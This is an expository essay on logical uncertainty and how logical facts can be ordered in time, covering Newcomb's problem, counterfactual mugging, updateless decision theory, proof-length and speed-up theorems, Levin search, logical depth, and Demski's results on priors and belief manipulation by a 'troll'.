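# Logical inductors and the timing of logical observations

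## Why a timeless fact can be early or late for a reasoner

Mathematical facts do not change, but people and machines learn them at particular times. Theories of logical uncertainty describe what a reasoner with limited computing power should believe about mathematical statements it has not yet settled. Many of these theories also order the statements, so that some facts count as early and others as late. The order may depend on the length of the shortest proof, the running time of a computation, the sequence in which theorems reach the reasoner, or the numbered days of a logical inductor, a formal reasoner from 2016 that revises its probabilities for sentences as theorems come in. A rule that orders facts in one of these ways is a clock. (These clocks are different from the logical clocks of distributed computing, which order messages between networked computers.) Decision theorists want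 such an order because in several of their problems the best choice depends on what an agent believed before it learned some fact, and it is unclear what "before" means for mathematical facts.

The digits of π give the simplest examples. Yee and Kondo's *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* records a 94-day computation, finished on 28 December 2013, which showed that the eleven-trillionth decimal of π is a 4. Their previous record had stopped at ten trillion digits, so in the summer of 2013 presumably nobody knew whether that decimal was even or odd, although the definition of π had fixed it all along. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) now puts the record at 314 trillion digits, after nearly 110 days of computing. The validation file from StorageReview (2025), whose server did the work, lists the same number of digits. The quadrillionth decimal lies beyond that computation,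 but the definition of π already determines whether it is even or odd.

### Theorems, proofs and logical omniscience

A formal theory consists of a language with an exact grammar, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last sentence is a theorem. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is the usual example of a formal theory. Anyone who has carried out a computation can write its steps as a proof in Peano arithmetic, so for every digit of π, either "this digit is even" or "this digit is odd" is a theorem, even if no one has computed the digit. A logical fact is a statement that axioms and computation alone settle in this way.

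Ordinary probability theory has no room for doubt about logical facts. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, lists three conditions that make an assignment of probabilities to sentences coherent. A trivially true sentence has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and for any two sentences A and B

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

If A implies B, then "A and not B" is a contradiction and has probability 0, so P(A) = P(A and B) ≤ P(B). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses "1 + 1 = 2" as A and a true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π as B. The claim about the digit is a theorem, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. Such a reasoner gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0 at once,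 which is called logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

Yuan reaches the same conclusion using models, the mathematical structures in which a set of axioms holds. Coherent probabilities amount to drawing one model at random, and a theorem is true in every model, so it has probability 1. A coherent reasoner may still be unsure of things that its axioms leave open. If it starts out believing Peano arithmetic and later comes to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has learned something, because the new belief rules out some models. A digit of π rules out none, because the axioms already determine it.

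People do not reason like this. Yuan assigns a probability of about one in ten to any particular value of the 10^100th digit of π, and it is hard to see what better answer someone who doesn't know the digit could give. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a logical fact that comes from not having done the reasoning or computation. In an early draft of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty about the physical world by imagining a reasoner alone in a dark room. Thinking cannot move the reasoner's belief about an unseen coin from 50%, but enough thought, with no new sensory data, can move its belief that the digit has a particular value from 10% to nearly 0% or nearly 100%.

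Several authors have proposed to impose P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be until then, which was the original question. But under this proposal the constraint takes effect at a particular time, so the proof becomes an event in the reasoner's history. A logical observation is the event of coming to know a logical fact. It can happen through a proof, a computation or a report, and the time required varies enormously. Yee and Kondo needed 94 days of machine time to find the eleven-trillionth decimal of pi, while a visitor to their web page can learn it in about a second.

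### Three questions about time

Describing facts as early or late conflates three questions. The first is how soon anyone could know the fact, given the least work needed to settle it. The second is when a particular reasoner learns it. The third is whether what comes earlier can influence what comes later.

With coins and weather, the order in which we learn facts tends to match the order in which they can influence each other. Nobody sees how a coin landed until it has landed, and the landing cannot affect anything that happened before the toss. With digits of π, the order of learning can vary without any such influence. Yee and Kondo's program spent 75 days adding up a series, then did a division and a square root, so the decimals came out together at the end of the run. The two of them therefore learned the 10.5-trillionth and eleven-trillionth decimals at practically the same time, although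 the 10.5-trillionth takes less work to compute. Someone who reads the published digits backward learns the later ones first. Neither order reflects influence, since all the digits follow from the definition of π and none causes another. However, a program that prints "pay" when the eleven-trillionth decimal is even does depend on that decimal, even if somebody correctly guesses its output before knowing the digit.

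Confusing these questions does little harm if a reasoner only wants true beliefs, but it costs money when others act on forecasts of what the reasoner will do.

### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's problem involves a predictor, a process that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast. The agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone. But if the predictor is reliable, agents who take only the closed box leave with $1 million, while those who take both leave with $1,000.

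Philosophers disagree about the right choice, even in a variant where both boxes are transparent. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that taking both is rational there, though he grants that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million dollars. He is criticising a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agents who follow it do, and therefore take one box. Neither side denies the feature of the set-up that matters for the timing of logical facts. The forecast comes before the choice in physical time, but if it is accurate because the predictor worked out what the agent's reasoning leads to, then it depends on the result of that reasoning, a logical fact that perhaps nobody had computed in full when the boxes were filled.

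In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $2; if both defect, each gets $1; if only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason separately both defect and get $1 each. If both players are copies of one program with the same input, their outputs must match, so the only possible results are $2 each or $1 each. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) calls such effects the logical consequences of a choice. When two programs always return the same output, choosing the output of one also settles the behaviour of everything that runs the other. No signal passes between the copies, and it would be odd to ask which of them moves first.

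### Counterfactual mugging and updateless choice

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a perfectly honest predictor, Omega, that tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has come up tails, the game will never recur, and Omega is asking. Paying now gains nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

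0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth $0. An agent that would gladly have bound itself to pay beforehand finds, once it knows how the coin fell, that it would rather keep the money. According to LessWrong's *updateless decision theory*, an encyclopedia entry, the two most common decision theories are both in this position. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they are evidence for, refuse Omega when the request comes and would have seen the value of agreeing if asked earlier.

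An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that looked best before the observation, where a policy assigns an action to each possible observation. In Dai's version, the agent is an algorithm that receives everything it has seen and remembered as one input. It looks through the programs that might describe its world, finds where they call the algorithm with that input, and returns the output with the highest expected utility across all those programs. It never sets the probability of the heads world to zero. Dai starts the agent with $100, so paying leaves it with nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100, so the difference is again $4,950.

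Updateless decision theory does use evidence, despite its name. In one of Dai's examples, the algorithm predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white ones, and is scored for accuracy. The best policy is to announce the share of red among the remaining balls, which is one half at first and four ninths after a red ball is drawn. Ordinary updating gives the same answers. The two approaches differ when something in the world, such as Omega's payment on heads, depends on what the agent would have done had it observed something else.

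### The same offer with a digit of π

Counterfactual mugging can also use the parity of a distant digit of π in place of the coin. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid in the even case. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an AI that writes a second program to face Omega in its place. The AI cannot compute the digit, which is the millionth, but the program will have enough computing power to do so. The AI has to decide only whether the program pays when asked. Making it pay amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI assigns a probability of 1/2 to each parity, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so the AI should write a program that pays. If the digit is even, the program will then hand over $100, even if the parity is as obvious to it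 as 2 + 2 = 4.

Nesov's original post stipulates that the coin is deterministic and that practically no world contains the other result. This weakens one argument for treating the digit differently from the coin, which is that the coin could have landed heads, whereas an even digit could never have been odd, so there is no other branch to care about. The expected gain of $4,950 came from the agent's ignorance of the result, and an agent can be ignorant of a digit too. The two cases still differ in what Omega has to work out. If the digit is in fact odd, Omega must establish what the agent would do if it were even, and this may have no definite answer because the supposition is contradictory. Omega can find out what the agent would do if told that the digit is even, by running the agent on a false report. But an agent that can compute the digit can detect that the report is false, which it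 could not do with a report about a coin.

The harder problem is deciding whose ignorance counts. If Omega offered the same deal on the parity of 0, hardly anyone would pay, because hardly anyone can recall or imagine a state of belief in which that was an even bet. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) contrasts a "stupid" agent, which cannot compute the outcome and should agree to pay, with a "smart" one. The digit is the same for both, but it is late for the weaker agent, which settles on a policy before learning it. It is early for an agent that knew the digit from the outset, and no earlier self of that agent ever stood to gain from the bet. With a coin, everybody can agree that "before the observation" means before the toss, but a digit has no such event to mark the time. The instruction to act on earlier beliefs is therefore incomplete until someone says how early.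 Dai does not settle this, because the algorithm relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for its beliefs about logical consequences, and Dai calls building one an open problem.

### What a clock would have to do

A useful clock would first have to rank logical facts, including ones that nobody has settled yet. A partial order, which may leave some pairs unranked, would be enough, because the moves of two identical programs in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, have no natural order. The ranking can still be hard to determine. For instance, the length of a statement's shortest proof is itself a logical fact, and finding it may take more work than finding some proof of the statement.

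The ranking should also be the same for different reasoners. If an agent and a predictor use different clocks, each may conclude that its own decision comes first and that the other will have to adapt to it. Running time already causes this difficulty because it depends on the method a reasoner has. Yee and Kondo checked their result in 46 hours with Fabrice Bellard's formula, which gives base-16 digits of π at a chosen position without the digits before it. Someone who had only the method they used for the full expansion would need about three months to find a single base-16 digit that far out.

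Finally, a fact that depends on another should come after it in the order. Imagine an agent whose program spends a year counting to a very large number and then, on its last line, takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A predictor skips the counting, reads the last line and makes its forecast within a second. The forecast comes before the choice in order of running time, but it would have been different if the last line had been different. An agent that mistook the order of running times for an order of influence would treat the forecast as already settled, take both boxes, and find the closed box empty.

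## Proof length and running time as measures of difficulty, 1936 to 1988

There are two obvious ways to order logical facts by how hard they are to settle. One is by proof length, the number of symbols in a fact's shortest proof in a fixed formal system. The other is by the running time of a program that computes the answer. Logicians and computer scientists studied both measures long before decision theorists took an interest, and their theorems limit how much of the resulting order different reasoners can share.

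### Gödel's speed-up theorem

One theory is stronger than another if it proves everything the other does and more. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that a stronger theory can also give enormously shorter proofs of theorems the weaker one already proves. He compared Peano arithmetic with second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of whole numbers, then with third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets, and so on. Pakhomov (2020) states the theorem with proof length measured in symbols. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a sequence of sentences about whole numbers, each of which has a proof of some length k at one level but no proof of length f(k) or less at the level below. With f(k) = 2^k, a sentence in the sequence with a thousand-symbol proof in the stronger theory would need more than 10^301 symbols in the weaker one.

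Gödel measured proof length in steps and never published a proof of his result. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss 2021) credits Mostowski (1952) and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) with proofs for length measured in symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps in the usual language of arithmetic. The result is stronger for steps, because there are infinitely many sentences that can all be proved within some fixed number of steps at the higher level, while no fixed number is enough for all of them at the lower level.

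Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski needed only one new axiom. Let T be a theory and σ the new axiom, and suppose that no program can decide which sentences follow from T plus the negation of σ. (This holds if T is Peano arithmetic and σ is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent.) For any sentence φ, T plus σ proves "σ or φ" in a few lines, because it follows from σ. T alone proves "σ or φ" exactly when φ follows from T plus the negation of σ. Suppose that a computable function limited how much longer the proofs in T could be than those in T plus σ. A program could then take any φ, calculate how long the shortest proof of "σ or φ" in T could be, and check every text up to that length. This would decide whether φ follows from T plus the negation of σ, which no program can do. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

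Consistency statements show how much proof length can depend on the axioms. Let Con(n) be the sentence that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. Peano arithmetic can prove each such sentence, but Friedman and Pudlak showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Con(n) follows as a special case, and its proof is little longer than n written in binary, which takes about log n symbols. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, replaces n by f(n) for a fast-growing f. A proof in Peano arithmetic then needs at least f(n)^ε symbols, while a proof with the added axiom still needs only about log n. A reasoner who assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent can therefore prove the sentence early, while one who uses only Peano arithmetic would take impractically long. This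 matters when a predictor reasons from stronger axioms than the agent it forecasts.

There is no strongest theory in which to measure all proofs. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) shows that for any sound theory S whose axioms a program can list, there is another such theory whose finite consistency statements have proofs in S of lengths beyond any computable bound.

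### Two statements that swap places

Two theories can have the same theorems and still differ in which of two statements is easier to prove. Daoud and Pakhomov (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, compare two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Both sets contain the same basic facts about addition and order. The induction system adds the principle that if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. The prime system adds, for each prime p, an axiom that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, ... or p − 1 on division by p. Both systems prove every true sentence of the language.

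Let D_n be the statement that division with remainder works for every divisor from 1 to 2^(2^n). Daoud and Pakhomov write D_n as a formula whose length grows only polynomially with n. To do this, they define multiplication by large numbers in terms of multiplication by numbers about as big as their square roots, and repeat this n times. They then prove D_n by induction, and the number of symbols in the proof is also polynomial in n.

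In the prime system, every proof of D_n has more than 2^(2^n − 1) symbols. To show this, Daoud and Pakhomov build, for each prime k, a number system that contains the whole numbers and infinite quantities of the form aX + b, where b is an integer and a is a positive fraction whose denominator has only prime factors smaller than k. X can be divided exactly by each prime smaller than k, so the axioms for those primes hold, but division of X by k fails. There is always a prime k between 2^(2^n − 1) and 2^(2^n), and D_n is false in the system for that k. A proof of D_n must therefore use the axiom for k or a larger prime, which appears as a line of the proof. The axiom for a prime p lists p remainders and writes out p-fold sums for each, which takes about p^2 symbols.

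The sentence to compare with D_n is R_p, the axiom for some prime p between 2^n and 2^(n+1). The prime system proves R_p in one line, and the induction system cannot prove it in fewer symbols, because a proof contains the sentence it proves.

| Axioms | Shortest proof of D_n | Shortest proof of R_p |
|---|---|---|
| Induction system | polynomial in n | at least a constant times 4^n |
| Prime system | more than 2^(2^n − 1) | about a constant times 4^n |

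Since 4^n outgrows every polynomial, D_n comes before R_p in the induction system once n is large enough, but in the prime system it comes after R_p. For n = 10 and p = 1031, the prime system proves R_p in millions of symbols but needs more than 10^307 symbols for D_n.

A lemma can reverse the order again. Adding D_n to the prime system as an axiom makes nothing new provable, but it gives D_n a one-line proof of polynomial length, which is shorter than the proof of R_p for large n. The same method can move any theorem earlier in the order. Pudlak also describes calculi that forbid lemmas. Without lemmas, proofs can grow so much that no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds the increase in size.

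Proof length also depends on how numbers are written. Daoud and Pakhomov write a number n as a sum of n ones, while Buss uses binary. The theorem that 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 takes millions of symbols to state as sums of ones, but in binary each numeral has 20 digits. A theorem about small numbers might have a shortest proof of about 10,000 symbols in either notation. If theorems are ordered by proof length, the trivial equation comes after this theorem when numerals are sums of ones, but before it when they are binary. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* treats calculation as rewriting that adds nothing to a proof's length, and finds that very simple rewriting rules shorten proofs by arbitrary amounts.

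Other changes of calculus affect proof length less. According to Pudlak, translating a proof between the most common calculi with lemmas lengthens it at most polynomially, so a proof of m symbols becomes one of at most C × m^d symbols, for fixed C and d. This could still reverse the order of two statements whose shortest proofs have 1,000 and 1,100 symbols, but a doubly exponential gap between families, such as the one Daoud and Pakhomov found, remains doubly exponential.

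### From the length of a proof to the work of finding it

Short proofs may be hard to find. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss quotes, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a sentence has a proof of n symbols. Trying every text of that length takes exponentially many steps. Gödel thought it quite possible that a better method would need only about n or n^2 steps. A machine could then replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, except for the choice of axioms. Buss points out that this would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. He argues against it because he thinks discovering mathematical truths is inherently hard. If Buss is right, statements with equally short proofs may need very different amounts of work to prove, and a clock should perhaps count computing steps directly.

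### Blum's speed-up theorem

In 1965 Hartmanis and Stearns, in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, observed that some computable sequences seem to have an "inherent complexity" that makes them hard to compute. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, and therefore no inherent complexity that a clock could use. *Favorite Theorems* (2005) gives the example of a problem for which any program that takes t(n) steps on inputs of size n can be replaced by one that takes log t(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be replaced by one that takes log log t(n) steps, and so on without end. Blum's theorem shows that such problems exist for any computable speed-up, not only a logarithmic one.

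Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971), prove the theorem by building such a function, first for memory and then for other measures, including time. They number all programs and choose a very fast-growing function h. To set their function's value at n, they look for the lowest-numbered program i, among the first n, that they have not yet crossed off and that handles input n with fewer than h(n − i) memory cells. They make the value differ from that program's output and cross the program off. A program i that computes the function is never crossed off, so it must use at least h(n − i) cells on all large inputs. But a programmer can store what happens to the first k programs in a finite table and simulate only the later ones, which have lower memory limits. About h(n − k) cells are then enough. A larger table gives a program that uses less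 memory, and the table can always be made larger.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft illustrate the consequences for real machines with two imaginary computers, one astronomically fast and one that performs one operation every hundred years. For some functions, for every program on the fast computer there is a program on the slow one that finishes sooner on all sufficiently large inputs. For large speed-ups, there is no general method for finding the slow computer's program.

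Blum's theorem concerns infinite families of questions. For a single question, the fastest program simply prints the answer. A one-line program that prints "even" or "odd" can give the parity of a distant digit of π almost instantly, but someone has to know which of the two to write. The least running time of any correct program is therefore not a useful measure of when a reasoner could learn a single digit. Such a measure has to time a fixed general method instead, and Blum's problems have no best method to choose. Hartmanis and Hopcroft also show that many functions have programs close to the best possible, so Blum's theorem does not show that computing the digits of π is one of the problems without a best method.

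### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a general search method that is at most a constant factor slower than the fastest program for any problem whose answers are easy to check (Chedid 2017, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*). Finding a proof in a fixed theory is such a problem. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the search runs all programs side by side, gives a program of length L bits a share 2^(−L) of the computing time, and checks each program's output. If some program of length L would find and verify an answer in t steps, the search finishes within about 2^L × t steps.

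This would give everybody a common timetable, in which a fact arrives when the search finds its proof. The factor 2^L does not grow with the size of the problem, but, as *The New AI* notes, it may be huge. For a program of 100 bits it is about 10^30. It also depends on the programming language. If the same program takes 130 bits in another language, its share of the time shrinks by a factor of 2^30, about a billion, and facts that rely on it may arrive after others they would have preceded. One is also free to choose the theory in which the search looks for proofs.

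Hutter extends the idea to problems whose answers are not easy to check, and avoids Blum's theorem by considering only programs with a proof of correctness and a provable time limit. His method takes at most 5 times that limit, plus a multiple of the time needed to compute the limit, plus a constant. The constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof that the program is correct, so the bound again depends on the choice of axioms.

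### Bennett's logical depth

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A random string has high complexity, although a program that contains the string can print it quickly. The first million digits of π have low complexity, but a short program must run for many steps to produce them. Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures this running time. One of his tentative definitions, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes, takes the least running time of any program at most s bits longer than the shortest, where s is the significance level. The definition allows these longer programs because one only a few bits longer than the shortest might be vastly faster.

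*What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) gives a later version of the definition. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Any quicker account of the object's origin then contains at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions. The definition does not fix s, however. Raising s admits longer and faster programs and so lowers the depth, until a program that merely contains the string qualifies. Depth also depends on the choice of machine, by a multiplicative factor according to *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015). Depth cannot indicate when the parity of a single digit would be observed, because a tiny program can always print a one-bit answer at once.

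### Which orders survive

Kolmogorov complexity depends much less on the choice of machine. Changing the universal machine alters it by less than an additive constant (*Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, 2013). A fixed translator program lets one machine run programs written for another, so every string's complexity rises by at most the length of the translator. If the complexities of two strings differ by more than the combined length of the translators in both directions, both machines rank the strings the same way. However, for any two strings, someone can design a machine that gives one of them a very short code, so the order of a single pair still depends on the machine.

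Switching between ordinary machine models increases running time at most polynomially, so the class of problems solvable in polynomial time does not depend on the model. For large n, a family of computations that takes n^3 steps will finish sooner than one that takes 2^n. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove that any two reasonable measures of computational complexity bound each other by some computable function, but add that this means little in practice because the function may be arbitrarily large.

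Large gaps in proof length between families of theorems survive a change of ordinary calculus, but new axioms can erase them or, as with D_n and R_p, reverse them. Some hardness does survive new axioms. Pudlak observes that a proof system amounts to a procedure that guesses a proof and checks it, so a lower bound on the time such procedures need is also a lower bound on proof length in every system with quickly checkable proofs. If a family of theorems is hard in this sense, new axioms may shorten the proofs of some members but cannot make them all short. No such bound fixes the order of two single facts. Either of two distant digits of π can have its parity come first if that parity is added as an axiom, so an agent and a predictor that start from different axioms need not agree on the order.

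## Beliefs revised as theorems arrive, 1967 to 2018

Proof length and running time do not determine the order in which a reasoner learns theorems. From the 1960s onward, philosophers asked how a reasoner's probabilities should change as theorems arrive. Researchers later found that, for a large class of reasoners, whoever chooses the order of the theorems also controls the reasoner's beliefs.

### Learning an implication as evidence

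In 1967 Ian Hacking made the laws of probability depend on what a person knows. As Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Hacking counts a statement as personally possible for someone who does not know it to be false. A person may therefore give A a higher probability than B, even if A implies B, until they can rule out "A and not B". Hacking required no minimum knowledge of logic, but he still faulted anyone who could be exploited by a bookmaker who knew no more than they did. Ellery Eells objected that, on this view, a person who is unaware of an incoherence counts as rational, however obvious it is.

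*Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber 1983) treats the discovery of an implication as evidence. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. On the usual Bayesian account, the oddity already had probability 1, so it could not raise anyone's confidence in a new theory. Garber answers that the new evidence was Einstein's discovery that the theory implies the oddity.

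Garber writes h for the theory, e for the evidence, and "h implies e" for a third sentence. He assigns probabilities without regard to the third sentence's internal structure, so it can have a probability between 0 and 1. The only special rule is that anyone certain of both A and "A implies B" must be certain of B. In Garber's example, e has probability 1, h and "h implies e" each have probability 0.4, and both are true with probability 0.3. Learning the implication raises the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A scientist who designed h to account for e knew the implication from the start, so it cannot raise that scientist's confidence in h later.

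Garber proves that suitable probabilities exist for almost any h and e, but this is a weak result because his rule also allows unsuitable ones. If h and "h implies e" had a joint probability of 0.02 instead of 0.3, the same discovery would lower the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.05. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, relax some of the assumptions, while Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that no approach of this type can solve the problem. Eells also objected that Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every tautology built from its sentences with "and", "or" and "not", some of which are far too complicated for anyone to recognise. In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed a reasoner that considers only a limited stock of sentences and has to be coherent only as far as its limited ability to prove things allows.

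### Two ways to take account of a theorem

These proposals leave open where the initial probabilities come from. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a prior, or set of initial probabilities, for all the sentences of a formal language. He defined it by a random process that draws sentences from a distribution giving every sentence some chance, and keeps each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept. The process eventually settles every sentence as true or false, and a sentence's prior probability is the chance that it is settled as true. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves that priors with a list of desirable properties exist, but only briefly discusses how a machine might approximate them.

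No program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that a program can still approximate Demski's prior by simulating many draws and searching longer and longer for contradictions. Each contradiction it finds changes the probabilities. Demski and Scott Garrabrant noticed that this change differs from a Bayesian update, and Demski described the discrepancy in *The two-update problem, part 1* (2014).

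For example, suppose a pool contains four sentences, A, not A, B and not B, each equally likely to be drawn. At first, all four combinations of truth values for A and B are equally likely, so A has probability 1/2. Then the program proves that A implies B.

Conditioning on this statement rules out "A and not B" and leaves three equally likely combinations. A is true in one of them, so its probability falls to 1/3.

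Demski's procedure instead repeats the draws with "A implies B" as an axiom. If A comes up first, A is true. If "not A" or "not B" comes up first, A is false. If B comes up first, later draws make A true half the time. The probability of A is therefore

1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

If there are finitely many axioms, one could define the probabilities with those axioms by conditioning on them. Demski thinks this misses the point, because the program would still use a method other than conditioning to handle each new proof as it improves its approximation.

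Demski also cites a paradox due to Paul Christiano. Two agents want to know whether every number has some property that a program can check. Every number does, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. Each agent has a machine that can check any chosen number but takes longer for larger ones. The weaker agent can quickly check many small numbers and count each success as evidence. The stronger agent has already proved the small cases and assigns them probability 1, so checking them does not change its beliefs. It has to wait for the machine to check large numbers, so its greater computing power seems to put it at a disadvantage. The paradox would disappear if proving a case raised the agent's confidence in the general claim as much as observing it would, but Demski warns that this is harder to arrange than it sounds.

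### Starting with no logic at all

*The two-update problem, part 2* examines an obvious remedy, which is to start with beliefs that contain no logic and condition on each theorem as it arrives. In the simplest such prior, a fair coin toss decides whether each sentence is true. Suppose the reasoner learns that A implies B, where B appears in no earlier theorem. As before, the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If A also implies a new sentence C, A is true in only one of the five remaining combinations, so its probability falls to 1/5. A third such theorem lowers it to 1/9, and a tenth to 1/1025. Each time the reasoner learns that a new sentence implies A, the odds of A double.

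For any sentence D, A implies "A or D", and "A and D" implies A. This gives infinitely many trivial theorems, which are enough to push the probability of A toward 0 or 1. If no theorem ever settles A, its probability can converge only to 0 or 1, and the order in which the theorems arrive determines which.

A more sophisticated starting point is Ray Solomonoff's prior, the probability distribution over what a universal computer prints when fed random bits. One can read the nth printed bit as the truth value of the nth sentence. However, the probability that the computer prints a logically consistent list of truth values for all sentences is zero. Bayes' theorem divides by the probability of what the reasoner has learned, so conditioning on all of logic would mean dividing by zero.

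Benja Fallenstein suggested giving the computer an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. The computer could then work out which sentences follow from which, consistent lists would have a positive probability, and conditioning would be well defined. But no program could compute the resulting probabilities, or even approximate them.

### Choosing theorems to control a belief

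In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that the coin-toss prior's weakness is much more general. The "mathematician" is any reasoner whose probabilities can be computed by a program, obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and are above 0 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic. The reasoner conditions on each theorem it learns. Let x be any statement with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A "troll" who shows the reasoner only true theorems can push the probability of x as close to 0 or 1 as the troll likes. Demski credits the following proof mainly to Garrabrant.

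The troll begins by finding a theorem t to which the reasoner gives a probability of at most 1/2 if x is true. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2, and a program could separate the two by computing these probabilities. A standard result of logic shows that no program can do this, even if it may give any answer for sentences that are neither.

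The troll then proves "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. This rules out "x and not t", so x loses at least half of its probability, while "not x" loses nothing. After rescaling, the odds of x are at most half what they were. To raise the probability of x, the troll finds a refutable sentence c that the reasoner considers at least 50% likely if x is false, and proves "c implies x". This removes at least half of the probability of "not x". The new probabilities still meet the three conditions, so the troll can repeat either move as long as the probability of x has not reached 0 or 1.

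Let x be the statement that the quadrillionth decimal of π is even. The first few steps might go like this:

| Theorem shown | The reasoner's view beforehand | Odds of x | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| x implies t₁ | t₁ is 40% likely if x is true | 0.4 to 1 | 28.6% |
| x implies t₂ | t₂ is 50% likely if x is true | 0.2 to 1 | 16.7% |
| c₁ implies x | c₁ is 60% likely if x is false | 0.5 to 1 | 33.3% |
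| c₂ implies x | c₂ is 50% likely if x is false | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| c₃ implies x | c₃ is 75% likely if x is false | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A computation of the digit would end the game, but until then the troll can make the reasoner almost certain of either answer.

Demski's troll adds extra theorems to the reasoner's ordinary stream. In round n, it takes the first n statements that are still open to manipulation in both directions, cuts the odds of each at least in half n times, and then at least doubles them n times. Some statements that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes stay open forever, because otherwise the reasoner's probabilities would eventually separate theorems from refutable sentences. Their probabilities keep swinging closer to both 0 and 1.

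Two reasoners who start with the same prior and condition on the same finite set of theorems end up with the same beliefs, whatever order they learn the theorems in. But there are infinitely many theorems, and at any moment the reasoner has seen only those the troll chose to show early.

Demski had hoped to do better by conditioning on the fact that t has a proof, instead of on t itself, which may be true without having one. The idea was that an agent planning for the discovery of a proof should treat that discovery as the event it learns about. The trolling theorem still applies if the reasoner accepts that whatever has a proof is true. The troll then lowers the probability that x is irrefutable. Since the reasoner believes that a true statement has no refutation, the probability of x cannot exceed the probability that x is irrefutable, so it must fall too. To raise the probability of x,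 the troll lowers that of "not x" in the same way, which works if the reasoner gives some probability to x having a proof. In *Questioning GLS-coherence*, Demski later calls this model of limited rationality "highly questionable", partly because of the trolling theorem.

The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. Any single update like this is hard to fault, and the damage comes from how the theorems are selected. Demski worries less about hostile outsiders than about reasoners that mislead themselves by their choice of what to prove next.

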